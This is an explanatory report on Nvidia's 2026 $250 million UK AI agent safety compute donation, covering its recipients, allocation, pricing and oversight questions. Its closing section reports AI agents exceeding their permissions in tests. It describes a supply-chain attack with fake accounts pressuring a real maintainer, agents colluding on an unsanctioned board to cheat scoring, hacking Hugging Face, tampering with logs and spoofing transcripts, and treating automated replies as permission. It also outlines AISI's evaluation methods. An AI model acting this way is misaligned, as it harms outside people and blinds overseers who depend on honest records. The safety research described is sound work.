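# Research supported by Nvidia's 2026 UK AI safety compute pledge

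## What Nvidia promised and who is to receive it

In October 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most of the world's large AI models, promised UK researchers computing capacity that it valued at $250 million over five years. The capacity is for research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps, largely on their own. Nvidia named three university recipients: the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by the University of Oxford; the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London (UCL); and Imperial College London. Most of the capacity is to go to other AI safety researchers in the UK. Dina reported in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (2026) that none of this was under contract on the day of the announcement.

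### Compute, agents, safeguards and open-weight models

Compute is the processing capacity used to train, run and test AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of calculations at the same time. Cloud companies usually sell it by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its output. Running a model once takes far less compute than training it, but every answer requires another run.

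Safety researchers need compute to test models and to train them. The same model can behave well in one trial and badly in the next, so a careful test takes many trials. To find out whether a new training method makes a model safer, a researcher has to train at least two versions and compare them. University groups can rent capacity, buy their own machines or apply for time on a shared supercomputer such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which already runs on Nvidia chips.

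An AI agent can do more than a chatbot between one human instruction and the next. An agent told to repair a software fault, for example, opens the files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps a hundred times. It does this through tools such as a browser or a code runner, and some agents control robots. A person can ignore a chatbot's mistake, but an agent may have deleted a file or sent a message before anyone looks. Unwanted behaviour means actions by an agent that its developer or user did not intend and would not accept, such as deception or exceeding its permissions. Public scrutiny of such behaviour grew after Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers disclosed cases of it, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026).

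A safeguard is a technical measure that prevents, limits or detects harmful behaviour by an AI system. Some are part of the model, as when a developer trains it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as a filter that screens its inputs and outputs, a limit on which files and websites an agent can reach, or a second program that watches the agent's actions and can stop it.

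Safeguards placed around a model work only while somebody maintains them, which is difficult with open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A developer that keeps a closed model on its own servers can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model, but it gives up most of that control if it releases the weights. A user with modest skill can then retrain the model to remove its refusals. Open weights also let researchers examine the parameters directly and change them in experiments. Researchers have to supply the hardware for this work themselves, and a donation of compute meets that need.

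The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. It was one of the first government bodies of its kind. In October 2026 it confirmed that it would test new models from leading developers such as OpenAI before release, as Carrillo reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026).

### The announcement

Nvidia made the pledge in a news release titled *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million to Advance UK Agentic Safety and Security Research*, followed by the words "Over the Next Five Years". Targeted News Service, which redistributes press releases, dates it 13 October 2026, from Santa Clara, California. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, presented the plan in London on Wednesday 14 October, and most press coverage carries that date. Carrillo, writing for Imperial's student newspaper, wrongly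 dated the announcement 15 October, since several outlets had covered it on the 14th.

In the summary at the head of the release, Nvidia called its contribution a "compute donation valued at $250 million". This is usually called an in-kind donation, in which the donor gives goods or services and assigns a value to them. Nvidia promised $50 million of compute a year, which researchers are to reach through UK-based companies that rent out Nvidia hardware. The support is capacity and contains no grant payments, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. Some reporters used looser terms, such as "investment" and "funding" in webindia123's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI. Both terms are misleading because Nvidia is not buying a share in anything and no laboratory will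 receive money that it could spend on salaries.

According to Dina, the research programme covers secure agents, open-model security and threat mitigation. Secure agents are designed to stay within their permissions and withstand people who try to hijack them. Open-model security concerns models that anyone can download. Threat mitigation is the broadest subject, which EconoTimes described as defending against threats in real-world settings. The Austrian news agency APA reported more simply that researchers will test agents that act autonomously and develop measures to reduce the risks.

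Nvidia also attached two of its products to the programme. OpenShell is a runtime, the software environment in which an AI agent operates, and Sentry is a related reference design, a blueprint that others can copy and adapt. Dina did not report whether researchers must use either product to qualify for compute.

All of this leans towards engineering and security. A group that wants to build a better barrier around an agent clearly fits the programme. A group that studies why training gives a model one set of goals and not another would have to persuade whoever allocates the compute that its work contributes to secure agents. It may well have a case, because the title of the release is broader than the list of subjects.

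Huang gave two main reasons for the pledge. The first was that "AI capability and safety must advance together." In his view, the means of controlling models have to improve as fast as the models become more powerful. The second was that Britain brings world-class scientific rigour to developing safeguards, which he called an essential engineering challenge. With more compute, he said, British researchers could develop, test and strengthen safeguards and turn their lead in research into practical solutions. These reasons leave out a commercial benefit. As Dina observed, the donation pays for access to compute that Nvidia's partners sell and that runs on Nvidia's chips, so it also brings business to those partners. This does not make Huang's reasons insincere, and a researcher who needs GPUs has little cause to mind.

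The pledge was one of several that autumn. Five days earlier, Nvidia had committed $1 billion over five years to American universities, quantum computing and government cloud providers. That commitment was four times the size of the British one and covered a much wider range of science.

### How Nvidia divided the compute

Nvidia split the donation into two parts but did not give the size of either. Most of the compute is for the wider UK safety research community, and the rest is for BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial to share. If "most" means more than half, the three university recipients can expect less than $25 million of compute a year between them, or less than $125 million over the five years. The figure could be far lower. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK*, there was also no detail on how the three would divide their share.

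Under Nvidia's own division, the three universities receive less than half of the donation, but some of the coverage suggests otherwise. Butcher (2026), in *Jensen's Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*, presented the donation as support for the universities and mentioned no other recipients. The News International wrote of "a key portion" for them. This emphasis is understandable, since a university such as Oxford is easier for a reporter to name than a community.

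The wider community is the vaguest part of the promise. It could include university groups elsewhere in the country, charities that test models, small safety companies and government researchers, or only some of these. The October reports contain no eligibility rules, closing date or address for applications, and no information on who will choose between applicants. That choice will decide what research the larger part of the donation supports.

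The three university recipients overlap. Oxford runs BOLD with UCL and Imperial as partners, and UCL runs SOFAIR with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. Imperial stands to benefit twice, through BOLD and under its own name. The smaller share of the donation reaches five universities in all.

Nvidia said that the compute would serve research on the safety and security of agents, but only Imperial's part, safety engineering and robotics, has safety in its description. ANI described the other two recipients' work as general AI research. BOLD is developing ways for AI systems to learn, adapt and work alongside people, and SOFAIR is exploring new open-source AI architectures and ways to make AI easier to develop and deploy. These descriptions are consistent with Nvidia's statement if BOLD and SOFAIR reserve the compute for safety projects within their broader programmes, or if Nvidia defines safety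 broadly. A list of projects would show whether either is the case, but neither Nvidia nor the laboratories had supplied one in the October coverage. Carrillo reported on 22 October that Imperial gave no details of the projects or departments that would benefit.

### Whether the AI Security Institute is a recipient

A reader might expect AISI, the best-known organisation in British AI safety, to be among the recipients, and one outlet reported that it was. The web page for trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), a report by APA, has a one-line summary in German saying that Nvidia is investing $250 million in British safety research and supporting the AI Security Institute.

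The article beneath that line does not support it. APA wrote that Britain is a leader in checking AI models for safety risks and that AISI is highly regarded, then described what the additional compute is for. It never described the institute as receiving any of it. Whoever wrote the summary probably merged two neighbouring sentences.

Other reporters treated AISI as background or left it out. The News International mentioned it to explain how Britain, without a major AI developer of its own, seeks a leading role in assessing the technology. Carrillo mentioned AISI's agreement to test models before release, but not in the paragraph listing the beneficiaries. ANI did not mention AISI, although its report covers the division of the compute and includes remarks by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. Narayan would have had good reason to mention a gift to a government institute.

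The reports confirm that Nvidia named BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial, but not that AISI will receive compute, help to distribute it or have any formal part in the programme. The claim that AISI is involved rests on a single summary line, and no reporter quoted Nvidia, AISI or a minister in support of it. AISI carries out safety research in the UK, so it could still fall within the wider community if Nvidia includes government bodies in that category.

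### The investments in five startups

On the same evening in London, Huang announced that Nvidia plans to take stakes in five startups: Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026). These investments, which could earn Nvidia a profit, are separate from the compute donation, which gives it no ownership of BOLD, SOFAIR or anything they produce.

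The investments belong to an earlier programme. In September 2025 Nvidia committed £2 billion to British AI startups, together with the venture capital firms Accel, Air Street Capital, Balderton Capital, Hoxton Ventures and Phoenix Court. That programme also had a computing element. In Nvidia's announcement, Saul Klein of Phoenix Court spoke of putting both capital and computing power in the hands of British founders. A report of Nvidia "compute for UK AI" may therefore refer to either the 2025 programme or the 2026 pledge.

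The work of the five companies, as EconoTimes and Butcher describe it, lies outside AI safety:

- Boltz builds AI models of biological molecules for use in drug discovery. Nvidia called it a London company, but Butcher found that every funding database, and the coverage of the company's own launch, places it in Boston, Massachusetts.
- Foresight sells software that predicts risks and delays in large construction projects, data centres among them. Nvidia sells the chips that fill data centres, so it has a direct interest in faster building.
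- Hiverge, in Cambridge, is developing an AI tool that searches for better algorithms.
- Prima Mente trains models on biological data to find markers and drug targets for Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and ALS. It already has an allocation of time on Isambard, as Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* records, and that allocation has nothing to do with the safety pledge.
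- Riverlane works on error correction for quantum computers, whose basic components fail too often to be useful without it. It was already collaborating with Nvidia on the use of GPUs for part of that task.

Any total of Nvidia's British commitments should keep the two schemes separate. Huang had also said in Paris on 13 October that Nvidia would announce $2 billion of European investments within a week, and Dina could not establish whether that sum includes the $250 million of compute. If it does, adding the two figures would count the compute twice.

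### What was fixed and what was undecided

The table shows where the pledge stood when it was announced and what had become public by 22 October 2026, when Carrillo's report appeared. The coverage up to that date contains no report of a signed contract, an application process or an award of compute.

| Matter | Fixed at the announcement | Undecided or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Size and duration | $50 million of compute a year for five years, at Nvidia's valuation | How Nvidia arrived at the value |
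| Form | Access to compute, with no cash | Technical architecture and commercial terms |
| Supply | UK-based Nvidia Cloud Partners, with the hardware in Britain | Which companies; none had a contract |
| University recipients | BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial | The size of their share, its division and their projects; Imperial had still given no details by 22 October |
| Wider UK safety community | Most of the compute | Who is eligible, how to apply and who decides |
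| AISI | No confirmed role | Whether it could receive compute as part of the wider community |
| Research subjects | Secure agents, open-model security and threat mitigation | Whether researchers must use OpenShell or Sentry |
| Five startups | Planned investments, separate from the donation | Whether the donation counts towards Nvidia's $2 billion for Europe |

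## How the computing capacity reaches researchers and what it is worth

Before researchers can use the donated compute, Nvidia has to arrange the capacity, a cloud company has to reserve chips in a British data centre, and someone has to divide the hours between projects. In October 2026, Nvidia had announced only the outline of this process. According to Dina, the provider, technical architecture and commercial terms are still undecided. These will determine how much research $250 million of compute supports.

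### From Nvidia to a running job

Nvidia first signs a contract with one or more Nvidia Cloud Partners, the companies in its partner programme that rent out its hardware. It could buy computing hours from a partner at a negotiated price, or issue credits that researchers spend with a partner of their choice. It could also offer something other than cash in exchange for capacity, such as earlier delivery of new chips. Researchers might notice little difference between these arrangements, but the cost to Nvidia could vary widely.

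Several companies could host the computing capacity. Nvidia (2025) named CoreWeave, Microsoft and Nscale as its partners in building large AI data centres in the UK by the end of 2026. The plan involved investing up to £11 billion and targeted 120,000 GPUs, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia expands cloud capacity with CoreWeave*. In June 2026 Nvidia wrote that the number of AI cloud providers planning to install hardware in the UK had doubled in a year, and mentioned that another provider, Nebius, planned to expand.

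The technical architecture covers the chip model, the number of chips at each site, the network linking them and the storage. Training a large model keeps hundreds of GPUs exchanging data continuously, so they need to be in one building on a fast network. Repeated tests of an agent are easier to spread out because each trial runs separately. Small clusters spread across several data centres would therefore suit groups that test agents but hinder those that train large models.

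Once a group has an allocation, its researchers use it much as they would any large shared machine. A researcher logs in remotely, uploads code and a model, and submits a job, specifying how many GPUs it needs. Scheduling software holds the job in a queue until enough GPUs are free, runs it, and deducts the GPU-hours from the group's balance. Eight GPUs running for a day use 192 GPU-hours.

The donated chips can run open-weight models but not closed ones. A group that wants to test a closed agent usually has to pay its developer by the token (a fragment of text), and the donation includes no money for that.

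### What $50 million a year buys

At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the annual $50 million buys about 16.7 million GPU-hours, or 83 million over five years. A year has 8,760 hours, so the annual amount is enough to run about 1,900 GPUs continuously.

The table repeats the calculation with market prices for two Nvidia chips, the widely used H100 and the newer, faster B200. The November prices are medians from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks the rates cloud companies advertise. The price for completed rentals comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). On-demand customers pay by the hour and can leave at any time, while reserved customers commit for longer and usually pay less.

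| Basis of the price | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $50 million | GPUs running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative low price | $2.00 | 25.0 million | 2,850 |
| H100, completed rentals, 16 October | $2.74 | 18.2 million | 2,080 |
| Illustrative middle price | $3.00 | 16.7 million | 1,900 |
| H100, reserved, November | $3.26 | 15.3 million | 1,750 |
| H100, on demand, November | $3.92 | 12.8 million | 1,460 |
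| Illustrative high price | $4.00 | 12.5 million | 1,430 |
| B200, on demand, November | $7.99 | 6.3 million | 710 |

A B200 does more work in an hour than an H100, and it looks like a poor bargain here only because the table compares them by the hour. Sarı cautions that the hourly price alone does not measure the cost of finishing a job.

### Discounts, idle chips and changing rents

Nvidia did not explain how it arrived at $250 million, and the amount of computing this represents depends heavily on the prices it used. Sarı found that on 5 November advertised rates for the H200, a GPU closely related to the H100, ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure, although the machines on offer were not identical. If Nvidia valued H200 hours at Azure's rate, $50 million would amount to 3.6 million GPU-hours, compared with 23.9 million at Beam's rate.

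Customers can also pay less than the advertised rate. In mid-October, the price of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes warned that the two measures use different data, so the gap is only a rough guide to the discount. If Nvidia values each donated H100 hour at the on-demand median of $3.92 but pays its partner the reserved median of $3.26, it would spend $41.6 million on compute it describes as worth $50 million. Researchers would receive 12.8 million GPU-hours, whereas $50 million in cash would have bought them 15.3 million at the reserved rate.

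The value would fall further if the partner supplied spot capacity, which is spare computing time that a cloud company can take back at short notice. Spot rates for mainstream GPUs were about 46% below on-demand rates in November, according to Sarı. Spot capacity suits jobs that save their progress regularly but is inconvenient for almost all other jobs.

Idle time is a separate loss. Reserved chips cost the same whether or not they are in use, and research demand is uneven. A team may want 200 GPUs for a fortnight before a deadline and none while it writes up the results. If chips reserved at $3 an hour are in use 60% of the time, each useful hour costs $5, and useful hours fall from 16.7 million to 10 million a year. A single queue shared by many groups would leave chips idle less often than a fixed block for each university.

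GPU rents rose for much of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts for an H100 went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reports that Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October. A rise of that size cuts the hours that a fixed sum can buy by about 15 to 17%.

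By late November, the evidence on GPU rental demand was mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese-language market summary of 4 December, drew on several price indices and found rents broadly stable after a small one-off dip in the on-demand market. One of those indices showed the B200's hourly rent rising from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months. Both accounts may be accurate, since unsold servers can appear some time before average prices move, but neither helps much to predict rents in 2031.

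Since nobody can forecast those rents well, it matters whether Nvidia's contract specifies dollars or GPU-hours. Suppose the rent starts at $3 per GPU-hour and falls by a fifth every year. Then $50 million a year would buy about 137 million GPU-hours over the five years. A fixed 16.7 million GPU-hours a year would provide only 83 million, and the final year's hours would be worth about $20 million. If rents instead rose by a fifth every year, $50 million a year would buy only 60 million GPU-hours over the five years, and researchers would be better off with the fixed hours.

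A contract for particular chips would also be risky, because chips age. The median rent for GPUs released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while the chips that Sarı groups as the newest became much more expensive. If researchers start with H100s and still have them in the fifth year, the chips could be too slow for the models in use by then.

The price of tokens also affects how much the donated GPUs are worth. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that GPU rents and token prices moved in opposite directions during 2026, and CFi.CN describes rents rising while tokens became cheaper. A group that only needs answers from an existing open-weight model may therefore do better buying tokens from a company that runs the model on its own machines. Donated GPUs are worth most to researchers who retrain a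 model or examine its parameters, which usually requires direct control of the hardware.

### Britain's public research computers

UK researchers can already apply for free time on public machines. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, formally opened in July 2025 and has about 5,500 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each GH200 combines a central processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge, formed the original core of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which the government guidance *AIRR compute opportunity* calls a national cluster of advanced computers. A third machine, Zenith, has since joined.

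If every chip in Isambard-AI ran all year, the machine would supply about 48 million GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, Nvidia's annual $50 million would buy roughly a third of that. This is a large addition for one field, since Isambard-AI serves researchers in many fields, from fusion physics to medicine.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, manages access to the AIRR. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three access routes, none of which comes with money. The general rules in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* require every project to take place in the UK and aim to benefit it.

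| Route | Who can apply | Compute for each project | Equivalent in GPUs running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours in three months | Up to 5 |
| Rapid Access | UK-registered small and medium-sized organisations | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours in three months | Up to 9 |
| AI Open Access | UK researchers and AI developers in priority subjects | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours in 6 or 12 months | 6 to 160 over 12 months |

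UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* recommends Gateway for first-time users and for testing code before a larger application. UKRI accepts Gateway and Rapid Access applications throughout the year and decides on them promptly, while AI Open Access has fixed deadlines.

The most recent AI Open Access round closed on 17 July 2026, and projects could start from 24 August. UKRI set aside up to 8 million GPU-hours for it, about half of what Nvidia's annual contribution would buy at $3 per GPU-hour. According to the *AI open access call* (2026), UKRI first checks that each application is eligible. Each applicant then scores up to five other applicants' proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline forfeits their own application. UKRI keeps the pools of reviewers separate so that applicants cannot improve their own ranking by scoring others harshly.

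UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. Proposals in the top tier get hours first, and those in the middle tier share what remains, with a partial lottery to choose between proposals of similar quality. Applicants must show that they have used GPUs before and that their research cannot progress without more of them.

AI safety was not among the priority subjects for that round, which were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. A safety group could have applied under the first subject, since it includes new algorithms and software tools, but it would have competed with projects much closer to the purpose of the call. Outside AI Open Access, a university group could request at most 10,000 GPU-hours, through the Gateway route. Nvidia's donation could therefore help most with safety projects that are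 too large for Gateway and fit poorly with the government's scientific priorities.

The government has also tried renting from commercial clouds, which is closer to Nvidia's plan. Under the *Cloud access call* (2026), small and medium-sized businesses could apply in July 2026 for up to £400,000 each in credits to spend with approved providers. At $1.32 to the pound and $3 per GPU-hour, the maximum award would buy about 176,000 GPU-hours. The government aimed to support around 20 projects at a total cost of up to £8 million. Nvidia's annual $50 million is nearly five times that total.

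### What an allocation process has to settle

Whoever distributes Nvidia's compute will face the same questions as UKRI, starting with who is eligible. In the AI Open Access round, academic project leaders had to be employed at lecturer level or above, so doctoral students and most junior researchers could not lead projects. Business applicants had to pay part of their project's costs. Nvidia has promised most of the compute to a wider safety community, which it has not defined. Rules copied from UKRI could exclude some of the small charities and independent researchers in that community.

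Peer review is harder to arrange in a small field like AI safety. When applicants score each other's proposals, many will recognise the work of a collaborator or competitor. Overseas reviewers would reduce this problem, as would a lottery among proposals that pass a quality threshold.

The allocator also needs rules on priority. UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade may pause any project on the AIRR to make room for urgent national work, though they promise to give as much notice as possible. A cloud company may be tempted to favour paying customers when capacity is short, so researchers would need a guarantee that it cannot put their jobs behind commercial ones.

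Data security deserves more attention in AI safety research than in most sciences. Researchers collect prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and some train models to misbehave to study the result. Agents under test may try to reach systems outside the experiment. The host would need to isolate these projects from its other customers, limit their internet access and decide which of its staff can see the files. The government's cloud pilot required users to accept operating procedures, with civil and criminal penalties for breaking them.

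A small group may also need help to use the hours, because spreading a training run across hundreds of GPUs takes specialist engineering and the donation pays no salaries. For the cloud pilot, the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, supplies research software engineers to projects that need them. If Nvidia or its partner offered nothing similar, the compute would tend to go to groups that already have such engineers.

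### The American and AMD commitments

Nvidia's $1 billion for American science is four times the British figure, but the United States has about five times the population, and the $1 billion must also support much besides AI safety, including quantum computing and government cloud providers. Relative to the size of their field, British researchers may be getting more.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, pledged up to £2 billion over five years at London Tech Week in June 2026. Nvidia pledged nothing at the event, as Dina noted. AMD's maximum is more than ten times the value of Nvidia's donation, which is about £189 million at $1.32 to the pound, but it includes stakes in British startups that AMD could later sell at a profit. The pledge is more comparable to Nvidia's 2025 programme for British startups, also worth £2 billion. AMD's total indicates how much the chip companies are prepared to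 spend in Britain, but it is not a good measure of how much is available for safety research.

### Whether Nvidia is funding demand for its own chips

Nvidia can benefit from the business its donation brings to its cloud partners, because a cloud company with more income can buy more Nvidia chips. Critics can point to larger arrangements of the same kind. *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia began offering AI cloud companies a revenue-sharing scheme and credit support in July 2026. CFi.CN put Nvidia's guarantees for its cloud customers at up to $118 billion.

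Nvidia has agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, in a deal worth $6.3 billion that runs until 2032, according to Jon Peddie Research. If CoreWeave became the British host and had idle chips, Nvidia could donate hours that it would have had to pay for anyway, at almost no extra cost. This is only a possibility, because the provider is still unknown. The hours would be just as useful to the researchers who received them, even if they cost Nvidia little.

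However, the donation is too small to create much demand. It equals about 0.2% of the guarantees, and 1,900 GPUs would be less than 2% of the 120,000 that Nvidia and its partners planned for the UK. Nvidia has more to gain from goodwill and habit. Researchers who build their tools on Nvidia's software will find it hard work to switch to AMD's chips, and a safety group that adopts OpenShell helps make it a standard. This effect is also limited, because Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips and many British researchers already write their code for them.

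A more troubling possibility is that Nvidia could control who uses the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covered a claim that the company had told cloud providers to lease its GPUs only to customers it approved. The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) relayed August reports that Nvidia had halted its AI cloud financing deals, but Nvidia denied any pause. Nothing connects the alleged restrictions to the British donation, but a similar condition in the donation's contracts would let Nvidia refuse compute to a group that studied weaknesses in Nvidia's products.

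Even so, researchers would gain capacity they could not otherwise afford. The largest AI Open Access award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would cost about $5.5 million at the November on-demand price of an H100, far beyond the budget of an ordinary university grant. Money would not always be enough either, because Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 30% of H100 listings in early November. If a group would otherwise have no GPUs, the donor's benefit does not leave it worse off.

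That reply is convincing as long as the contract leaves researchers free to choose their questions and publish the answers. An independent panel should select the projects, and Nvidia should have no right to delay or edit a paper, including one that reports a flaw in OpenShell or Sentry. Researchers should be able to use other runtimes when their work calls for them. The contract should also set the price at which Nvidia counts each hour of computing against the $250 million, let groups carry over unused hours, and provide for newer chips as the old ones become outdated.

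It should also oblige Nvidia to find another host if the first one fails or withdraws. A five-year contract would bind Nvidia whoever was in charge. Until one is signed, delivery depends heavily on the company's leaders, whose position has already proved less secure than it looked in October. Financial News reported in *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim chief executive as Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) that Huang resigned as chief executive in November, and Dotson (2026) reported in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* that he was back in the post by 23 November.

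## Testing AI agents for unwanted behaviour

Testing agents is one of the most direct uses for extra compute, because a reliable test takes many runs. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A capability evaluation might test whether an agent can break into a computer network, while a test for unwanted behaviour checks whether it would do so without permission. One successful break-in proves the capability, but an agent that behaves well in one run may still misbehave in another. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes testing for unwanted behaviour as still at an early stage.

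AISI publishes its methods in detail, so its work is a good example of this testing. The work started before Nvidia's pledge, and AISI has no confirmed role in the pledge.

### Two incidents in July 2026

From 25 to 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran models from Anthropic and OpenAI on two cybersecurity challenges in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the tests deliberately allowed access to the open internet and had some safety filters off, because the aim was to find out the most the models could do.

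Some agents targeted real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to hide malicious code in software that other people install, which is known as a supply-chain attack. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. With so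 few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI let two people from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

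About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. Testers normally rely on transcripts, the step-by-step records of runs, to establish what an agent did. They also rely on agents in separate sandboxes to give independent results, but these agents had been sharing theirs.

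Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from the company's previous rating of very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed.

### How AISI built a test from the incident

In September AISI published an offline evaluation that deliberately tests for the same behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) applied it to three OpenAI models, using software from the family around Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, an agent that attempts them and a scorer that grades the results, so another group can repeat the test on a different model by changing one component. In June 2026 AISI announced that it was also open-sourcing other parts of its evaluation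 software.

To define the behaviour precisely enough to count it, the researchers divided a supply-chain attack into five stages: investigating an outside project, developing and testing an attack in private, creating a false identity, influencing a human reviewer, and delivering the malicious code. They counted a run as an attack only if the agent went beyond the first two stages, because those affect nobody outside the test.

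A language model then wrote 100 scenarios for the agent, following guidance on which situations tend to bring out the behaviour and which tools and systems to include. In each scenario the agent faces a hard cybersecurity challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. Most scenarios start partway through, with a summary of the work so far. Agents routinely write such summaries, called compaction messages, when a long task produces more text than the model can process at once. Starting from a summary saves the compute that the early part of the task would use, and it lets the researchers control what information the agent has. In the typical attack that Souly and colleagues describe, the summary's suggested next steps did not include a supply-chain attack.

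A second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the computer network using a version of Petri, an open-source auditing tool that AISI had adapted for cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 wrote plausible results for the agent's commands and replies to its messages to maintainers. The simulation is safe and easy to vary, but a language model makes mistakes that a computer would not. The researchers therefore gave Opus 5 small programs for exact calculations, such as the digital fingerprint of a file, and let it go back and replace a response if the agent noticed an error.

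The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns per run. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off so that the researchers could observe the model's own behaviour. They could also read its full chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The agent worked unattended. Whenever it asked the user a question, it received the default reply from Inspect's standard agent, which told it to proceed using its best judgement.

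Language models also graded the transcripts. The researchers wrote detailed grading instructions, revised them and checked the grades against their own reading of the transcripts. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the agent was stuck at an early stage, so a longer test might have produced higher rates.

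The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early trials. It acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs on these scenarios and treated the automatic reply as permission in 44%, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. Frequent failures make a large effect visible in few runs, but the failure rate in these ten scenarios would greatly overstate the rate across all 100.

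Finally, the researchers checked the agent for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. A model that suspects researchers are watching for misbehaviour may behave better than usual, making the measured rate too low. AISI separates this from simulation awareness, in which a model identifies its surroundings as artificial. Simulation awareness can raise the rate, because attacking a simulated maintainer harms nobody. Souly and colleagues thought it may have contributed to GPT-6 Astra's attacks, but they still found the model's behaviour concerning.

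### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

During the July incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If an honest mistake caused the attack, better information should have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which AISI released in October.

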